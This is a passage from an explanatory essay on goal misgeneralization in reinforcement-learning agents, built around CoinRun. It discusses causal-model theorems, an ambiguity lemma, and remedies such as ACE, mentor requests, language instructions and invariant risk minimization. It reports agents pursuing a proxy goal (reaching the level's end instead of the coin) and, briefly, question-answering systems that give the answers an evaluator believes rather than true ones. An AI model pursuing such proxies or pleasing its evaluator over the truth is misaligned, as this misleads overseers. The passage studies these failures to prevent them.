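The two are equal at q = 1/6, which is where an optimal agent switches from column 7 to column 4. An observer who knows the reward rule can infer from the switch that the original probabilities differ by 0.2. The agent's response to a moved flag shows whether there is an arrow from the flag to the coin. When the flag is moved to column 4, the agent still jumps in column 7 if both objects follow K, but would jump in column 4 if the coin followed the flag. Richens and Everitt's proof uses such switching points to recover the whole graph. They also prove that an agent with a small regret reveals an approximate graph, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

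The theorem's assumptions prevent it from applying directly to CoinRun. It excludes tasks in which the agent's actions affect the reward by changing the environment, as moving a character does. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this restriction, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, cite a partial extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan. The theorem also requires the agent to perform well after every local intervention on every variable in the environment. An agent that finds the coin wherever it is but keeps falling into chasms when gravity changes does not meet this requirement, so the theorem does not imply that it has a complete causal model.

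The theorem also assumes that no single policy is optimal in every version of the environment. The ten-column game violates this assumption when the lights are on, because jumping at the visible coin is always best. An agent can do this without knowing how the generator places coins, as long as it has learned that the coin gives the reward. But the theorem does not address how an agent learns this. As Friedl and colleagues point out, Richens and Everitt take the reward function as known, whereas in CoinRun the arrow from the coin to the reward is the one in doubt.

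### Guarantees and lucky guesses

Even where the theorem applies, it does not restrict how an agent acquires the right model. If a network's biases happened to favour coins over flags, training could produce a coin-seeker from data that support both goals equally. Richens and Everitt write that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, but they acknowledge that the biases of deep learning may be enough to find good policies in many real tasks.

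Let r be the probability that a training algorithm produces a coin-seeker from the ten-column data, and suppose that it otherwise produces a flag-seeker. The data are the same under both reward rules, so

P(right goal | coin rule) = r

P(right goal | flag rule) = 1 − r.

An algorithm that always produces a coin-seeker is always right under the coin rule and always wrong under the flag rule. No algorithm can be right more than half the time under both rules. The default levels therefore cannot guarantee correct generalization, which is a weaker conclusion than the impossibility Carey and colleagues state.

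In CoinRun, r seems to be low. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests that training favours simple goals because they fix fewer of the network's parameters, leaving more ways to implement them. With three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves a line, which a search is less likely to hit. The post compares "go to the end" with the clearly more complex "pick up the coin and go to the end". It does not consider "go to the coin", which fits the training levels just as well and is not obviously more complex than "go to the end". One commenter thought the order in which a network learns things might matter more than simplicity.

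Preferences that training leaves open can still follow a pattern. Brown and Young tested their maze agents on pairs of objects where training had given the agents no reason to favour either object. They fitted a score to each object for each agent. For 89.73% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. In the yellow-line maze, by contrast, the apparent preference depended on colour channels and random seeds. A designer who has tested many similar agents may therefore be able to estimate r, but not from the training levels alone.

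### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl and colleagues define the limiting case in a way that does not rely on Richens and Everitt's theorem. Let U be the intended reward and Ũ another possible reward. The training environment is ambiguous between them if, for every training distribution σ,

the set of optimal policies for U in σ = the set of optimal policies for Ũ in σ.

A proxy Ũ diverges substantially from the target U if, in some distribution, every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. The lemma concerns a training method that may output any agent that is optimal for U in training. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, this method may output an agent that misgeneralizes its goal.

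The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every distribution. This agent is also optimal for U in training because of the ambiguity, so the method may output it. The agent then does very badly on U in at least one new distribution because of the divergence.

In CoinRun, let U give a reward of 10 for touching the coin, and let Ũ give 10 for reaching the spot beside the end wall where the coin normally lies. In the default levels, the character receives both rewards at the same moment, so the same policies are optimal for both. When the coin is halfway along the level, touching it ends the episode, so a policy that is optimal for Ũ would avoid the coin and receive nothing under U. The lemma therefore applies, and a training method that favors neither goal may produce the policy that seeks the end wall.

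The agents in the experiments did not behave exactly like agents that seek only the end of the level. The standard agent in *CoinRun* touched slightly more of the moved coins than the random rightward script did, so it was probably not avoiding them. The lemma shows only that misgeneralization is possible, not how often it happens or exactly which proxy an agent will learn.

The proof uses only half of the definition, that every policy optimal for Ũ is also optimal for U. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same one-way condition to decide whether a level is distinguishing. The proxy can therefore persist through training even if some good ways of getting the coin would score badly on it.

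The lemma also assumes that the method is indifferent, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it may output either agent. A known bias towards coins would violate this assumption. Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to AI systems that answer questions. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, a system that gives true answers earns the same reward as one that gives the answers the evaluator believes. The two systems' answers differ only on questions the evaluator gets wrong.

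A designer who cannot rely on such a bias needs information from outside the rewarded levels.

### Unlabelled levels and one bit of feedback

One option is to show the agent levels with the coin away from the end but withhold the reward. This removes the arrow from level length to the coin's position, as randomized placement in training does. The agent can then observe that the coin and the end are separate, but not which one is rewarded. *CoinRun* tested this with the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). After training on default levels, the agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and stored images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the end and the other to getting the coin.

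A "prudent" version of the agent maximized the average of the two candidate rewards. In another version, a person looked at one image for each candidate and chose the correct reward, which gave the agent one bit of information. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the changed levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

| Agent | Information beyond the default levels | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the script |
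|---|---|---|---|
| Random rightward script | None | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | Unlabelled levels | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with human choice | Unlabelled levels and one bit | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The researchers emphasize that ACE beat the script by more than four times the standard agent's margin. In absolute terms, ACE got the coin in about 21% more levels than the standard agent, but still missed it in more than a quarter of them. They note that their scores differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline. A member of that team confirmed the difference to them and considered their scoring method reasonable.

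In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. The prudent agent had a harder task. Touching the coin ends the episode, so to achieve both goals it would have to reach the end of the level first and then go back for the coin.

The results fit the diagram, since unlabelled levels helped and the human's choice between two candidates helped further. But the comparison does not isolate the value of that choice, and unlike the standard agent, ACE also practised in the changed levels. ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how the algorithm forms its two candidates, so outside researchers cannot easily check whether it would find the right ones in another game.

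### Asking a mentor

An agent could also ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. A mentor who knows the goal adds a path from the coin to the agent's behaviour:

coin position → mentor's action → contact with coin → reward

The path through the mentor exists only at steps where the agent asks for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in CoinRun. They trained one agent on default levels and another on levels with randomly placed coins. The second agent acted as the mentor, choosing the action whenever the first asked. They ran each experiment on 1,000 seeds and compared methods at equal request rates, since the cost of a mentor's time varies between applications.

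In the first approach, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain what to do, for example when its most likely action had an unusually low probability. It did better with each of the five uncertainty measures than with no help, even when it made very few requests. But it asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level.

The researchers then used an anomaly detector, which flags inputs unlike those from training. It worked better on the network's internal representation of the image than on the image itself. However, asking the mentor for help at random moments did better than the uncertainty measures and about as well as the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests help because many come early, when the mentor can still guide the agent to the coin.

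To find out how much better timing could help, they trained two controllers directly on levels with randomly placed coins. Each decided at every step whether the agent or the mentor should act. Both did much better than all the other methods, and even better than the mentor alone, but they used different cues:

| What the controller received | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
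|---|---|---|
| The game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The second controller asked for help near ledges, where many of the coins lay, and apparently ignored the coins themselves. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal representation does not contain the coin. The experiment does not quite prove this, because the controller might have ignored a weak signal of the coin that the ledges made unnecessary. Langosco and colleagues found signs that visible coins had some influence on their agents.

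The causal diagram suggests why the network represents the coin only weakly. In default levels, the coin provides no information that the end of the level doesn't, so tracking it has little benefit. This redundancy hides the coin's effect on reward and may also prevent the agent from detecting when the coin has moved. The mentor's help does not correct the goal either, because the agent in this experiment does not learn from the actions the mentor chooses.

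### Describing the goal in words

A designer could also tell the agent what to do. In ordinary CoinRun training, the designer's goal influences the agent only through the reward. A written instruction adds a second path:

reward ← designer's goal → instruction → agent's action

Starace's master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, explores specifying tasks in natural language. Its demonstrations include the instructions "turn on the light bulb" and "go to the key". The idea is that a sentence can specify a task more precisely than a single number. For example, "get the coin" and "go to the end" are different instructions, even though the two tasks earn the same reward in every default level.

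An instruction helps only if the agent has some other way to learn what its words mean. Suppose every CoinRun training level comes with the instruction "get the coin". An agent that takes this to mean "go to the end" still earns the full reward. Adding default levels with the instruction "go to the end" would not help, because the same behaviour satisfies both instructions. The agent needs to have learned the word "coin" elsewhere, for instance from captioned pictures or from tasks in which coins and walls are far apart. It can then use that knowledge to interpret the instruction in CoinRun.

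*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes feedback from a large language model as another way to use such knowledge. This too can separate the coin from the end of the level only if the feedback covers situations where the two differ.

### Invariance across groups of levels

Some methods try to find the true cause of an outcome by comparing several sets of training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses the example of labelling pictures of cows and camels from different countries. The typical background may vary between countries, while the animals' shapes stay the same, so a model that relies only on relationships that are stable across countries should ignore the background.

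The method looks for a representation Φ of the input such that the same classifier w, applied to Φ, is optimal in every group e of training data. In practice, it minimizes

Σ [ error in group e + λ · (slope of that error with respect to w)² ],

where the sum runs over the groups and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is measured at a fixed w. If w is already optimal in every group, all the slopes are zero and there is no penalty. If different groups would prefer different values of w, the penalty is positive.

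Suppose that a designer has two groups of CoinRun levels, with the coin at the end in 80% of one group and 90% of the other. The two features then predict the reward as follows:

| Event | First group | Second group | Two groups of default levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character reaches the coin | Always rewarded | Always rewarded | Always rewarded |
| Character reaches the usual spot at the end | Rewarded in 80% of levels | Rewarded in 90% of levels | Always rewarded |

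This assumes that the character goes straight to the given spot without touching the coin on the way. In the first two groups, only the coin has a stable relationship with the reward. In default levels, both the coin and the end of the level do, and splitting those levels by seed, difficulty or artwork doesn't change that. A model that relies on the end of the level therefore makes no errors in any of the resulting groups and incurs no penalty.

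*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, describes variation in the spurious correlation as crucial to the method, and its experiments vary the correlation's strength between groups. Such variation does not guarantee success. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the original guarantee for linear models holds only if the groups are diverse enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple case in which the method selects one stable predictor over another that generalizes better.

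The designer must also record which group each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that a standard dataset of handwritten digits mixes writers from originally separate collections. This makes the training and test data more alike but discards information about which patterns are stable. A designer with several versions of a level generator should therefore keep each version's levels separate.

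None of this helps when every training level has the coin at the end. If the share of levels with the coin there differs between two groups, at least one group must include training levels with the coin elsewhere.
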